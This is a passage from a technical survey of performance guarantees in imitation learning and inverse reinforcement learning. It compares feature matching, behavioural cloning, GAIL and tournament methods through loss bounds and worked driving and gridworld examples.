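2. Since Av = 0, we have Au = A(μ_E − μ(π)), which is shorter than ε. A stretches u by at least σ(A), so u is shorter than ε/σ(A). The length of w* is 1, so |w*·u| < ε/σ(A).
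3. By the definition of ρ, |w*·v| ≤ ρ‖v‖₂. Because v is a projection of μ_E − μ(π), it is no longer than diam μ(Π).

This is the earlier bound in a different form. The part of w* perpendicular to the kernel gives a reward that the learner can express with a weight vector of length at most 1/σ(A), so the mismatch term is at most ε/σ(A). The part in the kernel is the residual's weight vector, and ρ is its length.

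For a worked case, let φ contain a car's gap to the vehicle ahead and its gap to the vehicle behind, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The driver's weights are 0.8 and 0.6. Suppose γ = 0.99 and policies can achieve any combination of totals between 0 and 100, so the diameter is about 141. Three learners match the expert exactly on what they see:

| Learner sees | ρ | σ(A) | Haug and colleagues' bound | Largest possible loss |
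|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ahead | 0.6 | 1 | 85 | 60 |
| Gap behind | 0.8 | 1 | 113 | 80 |
| Sum of the two gaps | 0.14 | 1.41 | 20 | 20 |

A single sensor for the sum of the two gaps is much safer than an accurate sensor for either gap alone, because the driver cares about both gaps almost equally. A tolerance of ε = 5 adds 5 to the bound in the first two rows and 3.5 in the third.

The bound is loose in the first two rows because the diameter includes differences the learner can see and has already removed. Haug and colleagues themselves call the bound overly conservative, because learners in their gridworld tests often did well even at fairly high teaching risk.

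A teaching risk of zero does not guarantee a small loss either. In the earlier stunt driver example, the two speed readings together determine whether the tyres slip, so ρ = 0. But 1/σ(A) is about 141, so even a tolerance of 0.1 allows a loss of about 14.

A teacher who knows A and w* can reduce ρ by giving the learner another feature, which adds a row to A. Haug and colleagues propose choosing the available feature that lowers ρ the most. Supplying w*·φ as a feature would reduce ρ to zero, but that amounts to telling the learner the reward. In *Learner-aware Teaching*, Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) instead adapt the demonstrations to the learner's own preferences or constraints, and report large gains over a teacher who ignores them.

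### When an optimal expert looks suboptimal

In the five-cell gridworld, the best policy looked optimal only under a weight of zero. Haug and colleagues prove more generally that if ρ > 0, a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express, except the one that is zero everywhere. They assume that the set of achievable feature expectations has a non-empty interior and a smooth boundary. At any point on a smooth boundary, only one direction of weights makes that point the best. For a truly optimal policy, this direction is w*. Every reward the learner can express has weights perpendicular to the kernel of A. When ρ > 0, w* is not perpendicular to the kernel, so none of those rewards has weights in the direction of w*.

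A second theorem limits how bad the expert can look. For some weight vector of length 1 on the learner's features, the expert falls short of the best policy by at most

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1−ρ²)

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The limit shrinks to zero with ρ, so a learner that lacks only a little of the reward can still find a reward under which the expert is nearly optimal.

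The smoothness assumption is a serious restriction. Skalse and colleagues note that, with finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. Feature expectations are a linear function of occupancy measures, so they form a polytope too. With two or more features, its boundary is not smooth, and the same corner can be optimal for many weight vectors.

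This happens in the example with the two gaps. The best policy keeps both gaps as large as possible. It looks optimal under the reward "more total space is better" to a learner that sees only the sum of the gaps, even though ρ = 0.14. The second theorem allows a shortfall of about 29, but the actual shortfall is zero. The theorem's proof does not use smoothness, so it holds for polytopes with any ρ below 1.

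### What each measure requires

| Measure | Needed from the reward | Needed from the environment and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Largest residual | R* in every state, or a limit on the residual | Nothing beyond γ |
| Largest residual and total variation | The same | Both occupancy measures |
| Average residual and coverage | R* on a sample of the data | Coverage coefficients of both policies |
| Largest residual with shaping removed | R* for every state and action | Transition probabilities |
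| Range of values | The same | Transition probabilities and starting distribution |
| Teaching risk | The true features and their weights | The learner's matrix A and the diameter |

Every measure in the table requires the true reward or a limit on how far it is from a linear function of the features. Since the true reward is unknown, the designer has to base the limit on other knowledge, such as confidence that an omitted concern could never add or subtract more than 0.05 per step.

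The average residual is the easiest to estimate, because an expert can rate a sample of situations. If no residual exceeds 1 in absolute value and the weights are chosen before the ratings are collected, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 600 ratings are enough to be 95% sure that the true average is at most 0.05 above the sample average. But the coverage bound multiplies this margin along with the average, so with γ = 0.99 and coverage coefficients of 2, the margin alone adds 20 to the bound on the policy loss.

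## Guarantees that hold for any bounded reward

Every measure in the last section required the true reward, or a limit on how far it is from linear. A learner needs neither if it matches more of the expert's behaviour than a short list of features captures. The bound on policy loss then depends on the reward only through its size, though the learner usually needs more data.

### Matching the whole occupancy measure

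Let R_max be the largest absolute reward. With w = 0, the residual is the whole reward, and the identity for the policy loss becomes

V(π_E) − V(π) = ⟨R*, d_E − d_π⟩/(1−γ) ≤ R_max ‖d_E − d_π‖₁/(1−γ)

Here ‖d_E − d_π‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, which is twice their total variation distance. No smaller bound holds for every reward, because the loss equals the bound when the reward is R_max where the expert spends more time than the learner and −R_max everywhere else. In the police example with a 5% difference in behaviour, the absolute differences add up to 0.1, so the bound is 10, which is the exact loss.

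If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 from each puts them between -1/2 and 1/2 without changing any comparison between policies, so the bound is half as large.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is designed to produce this kind of match. In its ideal form, it minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence J between the two occupancy measures, which is larger when samples from the two are easier to tell apart. Xu and colleagues show that the policy loss is at most 2√2·R_max√J/(1−γ). With J = 0.0001, γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the bound is about 2.8.

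*Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025) restates the standard result that an occupancy measure determines its policy, by the same rule that converts a mixed policy into an ordinary one. A learner that exactly matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities as the expert in every state the expert visits. It loses no value relative to the expert, but it also cannot improve on a poor one.

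### One feature per state

Feature matching becomes occupancy matching if every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Any reward that depends only on the state is then linear in the features, with R*(s) as the weight on state s, and the residual is zero. But the absolute values of the weights can sum to as much as |S|, the number of states, and the Euclidean norm of the weight vector can be as large as √|S|.

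On the grid with 16,384 cells, that length is 128. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 then requires a matching tolerance of 0.078, for which Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sample size of about 720 billion demonstrations.

Most of that figure again comes from ignoring that exactly one feature equals 1 at a time. Each demonstration gives a list of visit frequencies that sum to 1. The expected sum of absolute differences between d_E and the average of m such lists is at most √(|S|/m). A learner that matches this average as closely as it can is at most twice as far from d_E as the average is, because it could have chosen the expert's own policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a 5% chance of failure, about 1.7 million demonstrations are then enough. The same calculation for 64 block features gives about 11,000, so removing the residual this way takes more than 150 times as many demonstrations.

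Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, prove a bound of the same form for episodes of H steps, with expected loss at most a constant times H√(|S|/N), where N is the number of demonstrations. They also show that the slow 1/√N rate is inherent to matching recorded frequencies, so a better proof would not improve it.

Their example has two states and two actions. The expert's action leads to either state with equal probability, and the agent then stays there for the rest of the episode. Only one of the states gives a reward. In 100 demonstrations, the split between the states typically differs from 50:50 by about five percentage points. If the demonstrations reach the rewarding state only 45 times, the learner can match them more closely by sometimes taking the action the expert never took. This creates a mismatch in one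 step and removes one from every later step, but it loses about 5% of the reward available in an episode.

### Copying the expert's actions

In that example, a learner that copied the expert's action would lose nothing. This approach, called behavioural cloning, trains a classifier on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. It needs no model of the environment and no reward features.

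Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, analysed cloning partly because a designer may be unable or unwilling to assume a linear reward. Their episodes last H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and R_max. Suppose that the learned policy is deterministic and that, at every time step, it disagrees with the expert's action at most a fraction η of the time in the states the expert visits. Then

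V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ 2√η·H²R_max

The argument is simplest for a deterministic expert. The learner departs from the expert's path in at most a fraction ηH of episodes, and each departure reduces the return by at most HR_max, so the loss is at most ηH²R_max.

The bound contains a square root because the expert's policy may be stochastic. The expert may then disagree with the learner occasionally in every state or often in a few. Syed and Schapire choose a threshold t and call a state good if the expert takes the learner's action there with probability at least 1 − t. At most a fraction η/t of the expert's states are bad. The good states contribute at most tH²R_max to the loss and the bad ones at most (η/t)H²R_max. Setting t = √η minimises the sum of these two bounds.

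With H = 100 and R_max = 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires no more than one error per 1,000 actions if the expert is deterministic, and no more than one per four million if it is not.

The loss bound can be tighter when the expert is close to optimal. An optimal driver who tosses a coin between two equally good actions will disagree with any deterministic learner half the time, but the learner loses nothing by always picking the same one. Syed and Schapire's second theorem bounds the loss by 4ηH³R_max plus the amount by which the expert falls short of optimal. If the expert is optimal, this bound is smaller than the first whenever the first is nontrivial.

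### Why one cloning bound exceeds the largest possible loss

Xu and colleagues give a version for discounted rewards. Let κ be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the learner's action probabilities from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. This is the quantity that cloning usually minimises. Their bound is

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ 2√2·R_max√κ/(1−γ)²

One factor of 1/(1−γ) converts a difference in occupancy into a difference in value, as before. The other is needed because an early wrong action can take the learner to states the expert never visited. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.0001 and R_max = 1, the bound is 283, although the values of two policies can differ by at most 200.

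This is due more to the proof than to cloning. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which converts KL divergence into total variation distance, with a constant twice as large as necessary. The sharp version gives 141.

Most of the remaining slack comes from adding up the errors step by step. We can compare whole episodes instead. Imagine that an episode stops after each step with probability 1−γ, so that the last state–action pair has exactly the distribution d_π. KL divergence adds up along an episode, so the divergence between the expert's episodes and the learner's is κ/(1−γ), or 0.01 here. Applying Pinsker's inequality once, to this total, gives

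V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ √2·R_max√κ/(1−γ)^(3/2)

and the bound falls to 14.1. In the two-branch example where the learner takes the good branch 85% of the time instead of 90%, κ is about 0.00011. The step-by-step bound is about 295, the whole-episode bound is 14.8 and the true loss is 9.9.

If the expert is deterministic, the same reasoning gives 2R_max·κ/(1−γ)², which is only 2 at κ = 0.0001.

### How many demonstrations cloning needs

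Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also compare whole episodes, and they obtain a bound in terms of the number of demonstrations n. The learner chooses, from a class Π of candidate policies, the one that assigns the highest probability to the recorded actions. The total reward in an episode can take any form as long as it lies between 0 and R. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

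V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

Earlier bounds had an extra factor equal to the episode length. Foster and colleagues avoid it by using the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them chooses the actions, because the two behave identically until their first disagreement. The disagreement probability measured on the expert's episodes therefore also applies to the learner's.

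The extra factor returns if the policy has separate parameters for every time step, because ln |Π| then grows in proportion to episode length. The result is therefore consistent with an older lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues, in which the loss grows with H².

For discounted rewards between 0 and 1, R equals 1/(1−γ). On the grid with four actions, the class of all deterministic policies has ln |Π| ≈ 22,700. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 then requires about 1.8 million demonstrations, nearly the same number as matching one feature per state.

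Knowing more about the reward does not always help. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two candidate rewards and two candidate policies in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times H/n, even if it can question the expert during training. If the expert randomizes its actions, the bound on the loss shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, unless those random choices have little effect on the total reward.

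Later work has found further limits. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) shows that when the expert's recorded actions contain noise, the amount of expert data must grow in proportion to episode length, even if the learner can query the expert and knows how the noise is distributed. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) reviews results on continuous actions such as steering angles. A learner that is off by a hundredth of a degree at every step never exactly matches a deterministic expert, so neither the error rate nor the log-probability of the recorded actions is a useful measure.

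Experiments on simulated robots, which have continuous actions, give mixed results. Foster and colleagues trained a walking robot by cloning and found that longer episodes did not increase the loss when rewards were scaled to keep the total comparable. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares several methods given 64 demonstrations each. On a simulated humanoid, the expert scored 5,885, cloning 343 and GAIL 1,614. The paper's own method, which also learns a model of the environment, scored 5,816. On a simpler hopping robot, cloning reached 2,857 against the expert's 3,609.

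A learner with a simulator can combine cloning and matching. A cloned policy may act badly in states missing from the demonstrations, and matching helps by encouraging the learner to return to familiar states. But matching may also copy chance frequencies in the demonstrations, which cloning ignores. Swamy and colleagues (2022) replay the expert's known actions in the simulator to get a smoother estimate of where the expert goes, and then match that estimate. In environments with a limited number of states, the loss falls at the faster of two rates, H^(3/2)/N and H/√N. Running both methods and keeping the better policy does not achieve this in the worst case.

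### Test functions between the two extremes

A designer can also choose something between a few features and a feature for every state. For GAIL, whose discriminators serve as test functions, Xu and colleagues break the remaining mismatch in their bound into three parts:

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ C·(a + b + c)/(1−γ)

Here C is the compatible coefficient, the total weight needed to reproduce the true reward. The term a is the smallest mismatch with the demonstrations among the policies available to the learner, b is the sampling error, and c is how far training stops short of the best match.

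If the test functions cannot reproduce the reward exactly, the bound needs the same residual term as in the theory of GANs. Take any function f that they can reproduce, with coefficient C_f, and let d be the largest absolute difference between the two policies' averages of any test function. The policies' averages of f then differ by at most C_f·d, and their averages of the residual e = R* − f by at most 2‖e‖∞, so

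V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ (C_f·d + 2‖e‖∞)/(1−γ)

The grid shows how a richer class trades a smaller residual for a greater need for data. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most 0.002 between neighbouring cells, and that the designer divides the grid into square blocks with one feature each. The table gives the guarantee from 100,000 demonstrations, with γ = 0.99 and a 5% chance of failure:

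| Block size | Features | Loss from sampling | Loss from residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 41.3 | 0 | 41.3 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,024 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 12.1 |
| 8 × 8 | 256 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| 32 × 32 | 16 | 2.0 | 12.4 | 14.4 |

Accepting a small residual here cuts the upper bound on the loss by almost four fifths compared with using one feature per state. To choose the best block size, the designer would have to know or guess how fast the reward changes between cells.

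Using a separate feature for every state does not work with camera images. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) studies learners that see the expert's observations but not its actions. The paper describes a two-step problem with two candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. If the number of possible observations is very large, samples from the expert, the right policy and the wrong policy almost certainly have no observation in common. The mismatch measured with all bounded test functions is then as large as possible for both candidates, so the learner cannot tell which is right.

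Restricting the class solves this problem but adds an error that more data cannot remove. Sun and colleagues call it the inherent Bellman error. It measures how badly the class can approximate the expected value of a test function for the next time step, given the current observation, if the expert acts. Their bound multiplies this error by H², whereas a representation error in the reward is multiplied only by the horizon H. Total cost is at most 1 in their setting, so with H = 100 the guarantee is uninformative unless the error is below 0.0001.

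The error vanishes if the environment and the expert both respond gradually to changes in the observation and the class contains all functions that change gradually enough. The amount of data needed then depends on the dimension of the observations. In five dimensions, halving the permitted error requires 128 times as much data.

The test functions can also be complete candidate rewards of any shape. Li and colleagues assume that the true reward belongs to a class 𝓡 of candidates and that the learner can practise in the environment without seeing rewards. The number of demonstrations then grows with ln |𝓡|, so a thousand arbitrary nonlinear rewards require only modestly more demonstrations than a hundred. With a single candidate, the learner needs no demonstrations, because the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the true reward is not in 𝓡 but differs from some candidate by at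 most 0.05 everywhere, the residual term adds at most 10 when γ = 0.99.

### Assuming that action values lie in the class

The class of test functions does not have to contain the reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, compare reward matching with the matching of action values. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. For an episode of H steps, the policy loss is

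V(π_E) − V(π) = E_expert[ Σₜ ( Q^π(sₜ,aₜ) − average of Q^π(sₜ,a) over the learner's actions ) ]

The outer average is over the expert's episodes, so a learner can make the comparison entirely from recorded data. The action value also depends on the time step, which the notation leaves out.

This assumption can hold even when the reward is not linear in the features. In the two-road example, a feature that is 1 for taking a at the junction and −1 for taking b captures every relevant difference in action values, even though it is zero on the roads where the rewards occur. Its weight is 4.95, 99 times the reward per step, because an action value includes the rewards from all later steps.

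The larger scale is why the guarantee gets worse. Swamy and colleagues scale the test functions to a common size and let τ be the remaining mismatch per step:

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Bound on the loss | With H = 100, τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Practice in the environment | 2τH | 0.2 |
| Action values in the expert's states | Demonstrations only | 2τH² | 20 |
| Action values in the learner's states | Practice and an expert who answers questions | τuH | 0.1u |

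In the last row, u is the most reward that can be lost through a single wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover quickly, this method is about as good as matching rewards. If a mistake is permanent, u can be of the same order as H.

A clifftop path shows that the H² factor can be attained. The expert never falls, and a learner that falls loses 1 unit of reward at every remaining step. If the learner steps off with probability 0.1 at the start and makes no other mistakes, its mismatch on the expert's recorded states is 0.1 in one step out of 100, or 0.001 on average, but its expected loss is about 10. Reward matching would easily reveal the problem, because the learner spends about 10% of its time at the bottom of the cliff.

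Reward matching is also computationally demanding because the learner must plan whole episodes. A tree with four actions at each of 100 steps has about 10⁶⁰ possible paths, whereas matching action values in recorded states involves only 400 separate choices.

The class of action values also has to be larger, because it must cover every policy the learner might try and because action values depend on the environment as well as the reward. Li and colleagues report a 2025 result by Moulin and colleagues for action values that are linear in d features, in which the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss within ε grows with d/((1−γ)⁴ε²). For MWAL, which assumes a reward linear in k features, the number grows only with ln k/((1−γ)²ε²).

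### When a few features give the better guarantee

A designer with a fixed number of demonstrations must decide whether to accept a known representation error or use a method that makes no assumption about the reward's shape. On the grid, suppose again that the true reward lies between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and the chance of failure is 5%. The expert is deterministic. With m demonstrations, the guarantees are:

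- 64 block features: 1,045/√m + 200ε_R
- one feature per cell: 13,045/√m
- cloning, with every deterministic policy as a candidate: 18.2 million/m
- cloning, with a million candidate policies: 14,000/m

The first two assume the learner knows the environment and finds the closest possible match. A dash in the table means the bound exceeds 100, the largest possible loss.

| Demonstrations | 64 features, ε_R = 0.01 | 64 features, ε_R = 0.05 | One feature per cell | Cloning, any policy | Cloning, a million candidates |
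|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 43 | – | – | 14 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 20 | – | – | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 5.3 | 13 | 41 | – | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 11 | 13 | 18 | 0.01 |
| 10,000,000 | 2.3 | 10 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.001 |

If nothing is known about the policy, the 64 features give the best guarantee for any realistic amount of data. With ε_R = 0.05, the first method to give a better guarantee is matching one feature per cell, at about 1.4 million demonstrations. With ε_R = 0.01, it is cloning, at about 7.6 million. If the reward were perfectly linear, cloning would still give a better guarantee beyond about 300 million demonstrations, because its bound shrinks with 1/m and the feature bound only with 1/√m.

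The ranking reverses in the last column. If the designer can narrow the expert's policy down to a million candidates, cloning gives a better guarantee from 1,000 demonstrations than matching the 64 features does, and that guarantee holds for any reward. Li and colleagues similarly conclude from their own rates that matching is preferable when the class of rewards is small, and cloning when the class of policies is small and deterministic but the environment is complex and unpredictable.

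These comparisons are between upper bounds, and actual losses may rank differently. The last column also requires the expert's policy to be among the million candidates, an assumption that *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls impractical.

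## Guarantees when the model class cannot reproduce the expert

If the expert's policy is not among the learner's candidates, the learner can fall short even with unlimited data and a perfectly linear reward.

"Misspecified" can mean that the true reward lies outside the class of rewards a method considers, as discussed so far, or that no policy available to the learner behaves like the expert. A method that fits a reward and then optimises it can choose only policies that some reward in its class induces.

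Either failure can occur alone. In the earlier example, the reward is v² and the only feature is the speed v, so the reward is outside the span. But if the driver can pick any speed at every step, always driving at top speed is the best policy under both v² and the linear reward v, so a learner that optimises v loses nothing under v².

The reverse case arises in the police example when the product feature is included, so that the reward is exactly linear, but the learner's car cannot detect police. Police are nearby 10% of the time, whatever the driver does. The expert speeds only on a clear road and earns 0.9 per step. The learner does best by speeding all the time, which earns 0.8 per step. With γ = 0.99, the policy loss is 10, even if the learner knows the reward perfectly.

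Restrictions like this are common. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* mentions human drivers who respond to hand gestures that an autonomous car cannot recognise, and humanoid robots whose bodies cannot reproduce a person's movements.

### A tournament between candidate policies

The same paper gives an algorithm for a finite policy class Π that may not contain the expert. It is called STILE, for Scheffé Tournament Imitation Learning, and works as follows:

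1. Compute the occupancy measure of every candidate policy. This requires knowing how the environment responds to actions.
2. For every ordered pair of candidates, construct a witness function, which is 1 at the state–action pairs that the first candidate visits more often and −1 at those that the second visits more often. No other function with values between −1 and 1 separates the two candidates' averages by more.
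3. Average each witness function over the expert's recorded state–action pairs.
4. Score each candidate by the largest amount by which its own average of any witness function exceeds the expert's.
5. Return the candidate with the lowest score.

Let D be the smallest distance ‖d_π − d_E‖₁ between any candidate's occupancy measure and the expert's. For rewards between −1 and 1 and N independent samples from the expert's occupancy measure, the proof gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

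V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ ( 3D + 4√(ln(|Π|²/δ)/N) ) / (1−γ)

The reward can have any shape. The guarantee is agnostic about the policy class, and more data shrink only the second term.

The factor of 3 comes from applying the triangle inequality through the closest candidate, which lies at distance D from the expert. Without sampling error, the closest candidate's score is at most D, because its average of any function with values between −1 and 1 differs from the expert's by at most D. STILE's choice scores no higher. For the witness function that separates STILE's choice from the closest candidate, the choice's average therefore exceeds the expert's by at most D, and the expert's exceeds the closest candidate's by at most D. The two candidates are thus at most 2D apart, and adding the distance D from the closest candidate to the expert gives a bound of 3D.

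STILE can fail to pick the best candidate even with unlimited data. Suppose the car that cannot detect police has three candidate policies:

| Candidate | Distance from expert | STILE's score | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always speed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Speed 90% of the time, at random | 0.36 | 0 | 18 |
| Never speed | 1.8 | 1.8 | 90 |

The candidates differ only in how often they speed, so every witness function is 1 for speeding and −1 for driving slowly, or the reverse. The second candidate speeds as often as the expert and wins the tournament, but it sometimes speeds near police and drives slowly on clear roads. This is the familiar failure of feature matching, and it occurs here because the witness functions come from the candidates, none of which reacts to police. The bound allows a loss of 60.

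The sampling term is less of a concern. With a million candidates, a 5% chance of failure and 100,000 samples, it adds 7 to the bound, and a billion candidates would raise that only to 8.4. But a million candidates form about 10¹² ordered pairs, and the tournament is infeasible for a class of neural networks.

The size of the unavoidable term also depends on how one measures the misfit. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies imitation when the environment changes between training and use, measures it by the probability that a policy deviates from the expert at least once during an episode. A policy that always speeds differs from the expert in 10% of steps, but over 100 steps it is almost certain to deviate at least once, so its misfit by this measure is close to the maximum.

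### When the learner has to explore

STILE needs the occupancy measure of every candidate policy in advance. If the expert is outside the policy class, the problem is much harder for a learner that must find out by trial which states its candidates reach.

Li's doctoral thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), considers a learner that can run episodes and query the expert's action value in any state. If the policy class Π contains the expert, the AggreVaTe algorithm needs a number of episodes and queries that grows only with ln |Π|, which is about 14 for a million policies. If Π doesn't contain the expert, there are problems in which every algorithm needs a number of queries, to either a simulator or the expert, that is proportional to |Π|.

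In Li's construction, the path forks in two at every step. At one secret destination, one of two actions earns a reward of 1. Every other destination leads to a random final state, where one of two actions also earns 1, but the right action varies unpredictably from state to state. The expert knows the right action everywhere, so it earns 1 by any path. Each candidate policy follows a fixed path, and only the one that reaches the secret destination and acts correctly there is certain to earn 1. The others average about half that. Asking the expert about the early forks reveals nothing, because the expert can earn 1 after either turn. There are also far too many final states to learn the right action in each, so the learner can only search for the secret destination.

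One candidate in this problem earns exactly as much as the expert. The result therefore rules out any efficient guarantee of the form

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ min over π′ in Π of [V(π_E) − V(π′)] + ε

Having a candidate with no policy loss is not enough for a guarantee. STILE's bound avoids the contradiction by assuming known dynamics and measuring how differently the candidates behave. Suppose the expert always turns left when both roads are equally good, and this route misses the secret destination. The candidate that always turns left matches the expert until the final state, where it picks the wrong action about half the time, so D is only about 1/H in an episode of H steps. But the bound multiplies 3D by the horizon, so it allows a loss of about 3, although no policy in this problem can lose more than 1.

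An earlier version of this lower bound led *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* to add an assumption that makes its practical algorithm, GUITAR, work. GUITAR repeatedly fits a reward that distinguishes the learner from the expert, then improves the policy starting from states in the demonstrations rather than searching from the beginning of the episode. For episodes of H steps and unlimited demonstrations, its policy loss is at most

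Hε_Π + H²ε_opt + H√(ln |𝓡|/n)

where ε_opt is the inaccuracy of the policy search, n the number of rounds and 𝓡 the class of rewards. More computation shrinks the last two terms. The error ε_Π compares two improvements to the current policy in the states the expert visits: the one available from choosing the best action in every state, and the one available from the best policy in the class. It is the largest gap between them for any current policy and any reward in 𝓡.

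A policy class that does not contain the expert can still have a small ε_Π, provided it always contains a nearly equivalent improvement. But ε_Π can be as large as H, and then the bound grows with H².

GUITAR does not assume that the policy class can reproduce the expert, but it still assumes that the true reward belongs to 𝓡. Its proof begins by replacing the true reward with the worst reward in 𝓡, which is valid only under this assumption. If the true reward is instead within ε_R of some member of 𝓡 everywhere, the bound gains the usual penalty, here 2Hε_R, in addition to any error due to the policy class.

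### Fitting a reward to an expert no reward explains

Methods that obtain their policy from a fitted reward can fail in both ways at once. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) analyses a widely used method of this kind with linear rewards. The learner maximises its total reward plus β times the entropy, or randomness, of its action choices. Each weight vector then has exactly one best policy, called soft-optimal, which takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/β), where Q is the action value including future entropy bonuses.

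The method chooses the weights that minimize the gap between the recorded behaviour's score and the best achievable score. Unless the limit on the weights prevents it, the resulting policy matches the recorded feature expectations. The method is therefore feature matching that breaks ties by choosing the most random matching policy.

With unlimited data, the same weights also make the expert's actions as probable as any allowed reward can. Write KL(π) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learner's distribution over whole episodes from the expert's. The chosen weights then minimise KL(π) over all soft-optimal policies. With n demonstrations, the learned policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

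KL(π) ≤ min over w of KL(π_w) + (c/β) · ( d⋆ ln(1/δ)/n + B² ln²(1/δ)/(λn²) )

Here c is a constant, B is an upper bound on the norm of the vector of feature totals in an episode, and λ is the smallest curvature of the method's objective at the best weights. The effective dimension d⋆ measures how much the expert's feature totals vary between episodes, relative to that curvature. If the expert is soft-optimal for an allowed reward and the environment is deterministic, d⋆/β equals the number of features.

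The first term on the right is the divergence that remains under the best allowed weights, and it is zero only if some allowed reward induces the expert's behaviour. The rest shrinks roughly as 1/n, whereas earlier guarantees for such methods shrank as 1/√n. The estimated feature expectations and the weights are still off by about 1/√n, but the objective is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the weights raises the divergence only by about the square of that error. The theorem requires n to exceed a threshold and the objective to be curved in every direction, so that different weights produce different behaviour.

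### From divergence to policy loss

A bound on KL(π) is not yet a bound on value. If the true reward belongs to the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the divergence is not needed at all:

1. The policy loss is at most the largest loss under any reward in the class.
2. Let Δ be the largest error, over rewards in the class, in estimating the expert's value from the demonstrations. Replacing the expert's true behaviour with the recorded behaviour changes the largest loss by at most Δ.
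3. The learner minimised the largest recorded loss minus its entropy bonus, and it could have chosen the expert's own policy, whose largest recorded loss is at most Δ. The learner's is therefore at most Δ + βΔ_H, where Δ_H is the largest difference in entropy between two policies.

The policy loss is then at most 2Δ + βΔ_H. For linear rewards, Δ shrinks as 1/√n, and a designer can make β small enough that the bonus adds no more to the bound than the sampling error does.

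If the learner is limited to a restricted policy class, the expert's policy may no longer be available in step 3. The bound then gains a term equal to the smallest worst-case loss, over the reward class, that any allowed policy achieves. This term can be much smaller than STILE's 3D/(1−γ) because it ignores differences in behaviour that don't affect the return under any reward in the class. For the car that cannot detect police, it is 10 instead of 60 if the reward class contains only the true reward.

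When the true reward lies outside the class, the remaining route goes through the divergence. If an episode's total reward always falls within a range of width W, then the policy loss is at most W times the total variation distance between the two distributions over episodes, and Pinsker's inequality gives

V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ W√(KL(π)/2)

In the two-road example with δ = 0.05, suppose an episode lasts 100 undiscounted steps, one at the junction and 99 on a road. Every policy scores 99 on the only feature, so the feature's weight has no effect and the entropy bonus alone determines the learner's policy, which takes each road half the time. The expert earns 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 and the learner earns 0 on average, so the policy loss is 4.95.

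The feature expectations match, but the divergence is not zero. The learner gives probability 1/2 to the road that the expert always takes, so KL(π) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. No other weight gives a lower divergence, so ln 2 is the irreducible term. Episode totals range from −4.95 to 4.95, so W = 9.9 and Pinsker's inequality bounds the loss by about 5.83. Using the total variation distance, which is 1/2, instead of Pinsker's bound on it would give the loss exactly.

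The failure is therefore visible in the expert's actions, even though the features match. A designer who doesn't know the reward can still see that every demonstration takes the same road, while the fitted policy takes either road with equal probability. The probability that the policy assigns to the recorded actions is not enough on its own to reveal the failure. It would be the same for an expert who chose by tossing a coin at the junction, and that expert's divergence from the learner would be zero.

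A large divergence can occur without any policy loss. Suppose a driver can choose between two lanes at each of 100 steps, and neither the true reward nor any reward in the class depends on the lane. If the expert always keeps left and the fitted policy picks lanes uniformly at random, the divergence is 100 ln 2 ≈ 69, but the policy loss is zero. The divergence shows that the expert's behaviour has a pattern that the rewards in the class cannot explain, but whether that pattern affects the policy loss depends on the true reward.

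The bound also needs the width W, which is itself a fact about the reward. A designer who knows only that each reward lies between −1 and 1 has to use W = 200, and the bound on the two roads becomes 118. It is better to combine the two routes. Split the true reward into the closest reward in the class and a residual of at most ε_R. The direct argument covers the part inside the class, and the divergence is needed only for the residual, whose total over H steps has a range of at most 2Hε_R:

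V(π_E) − V(π) ≤ 2Δ + βΔ_H + 2Hε_R√(KL(π)/2)

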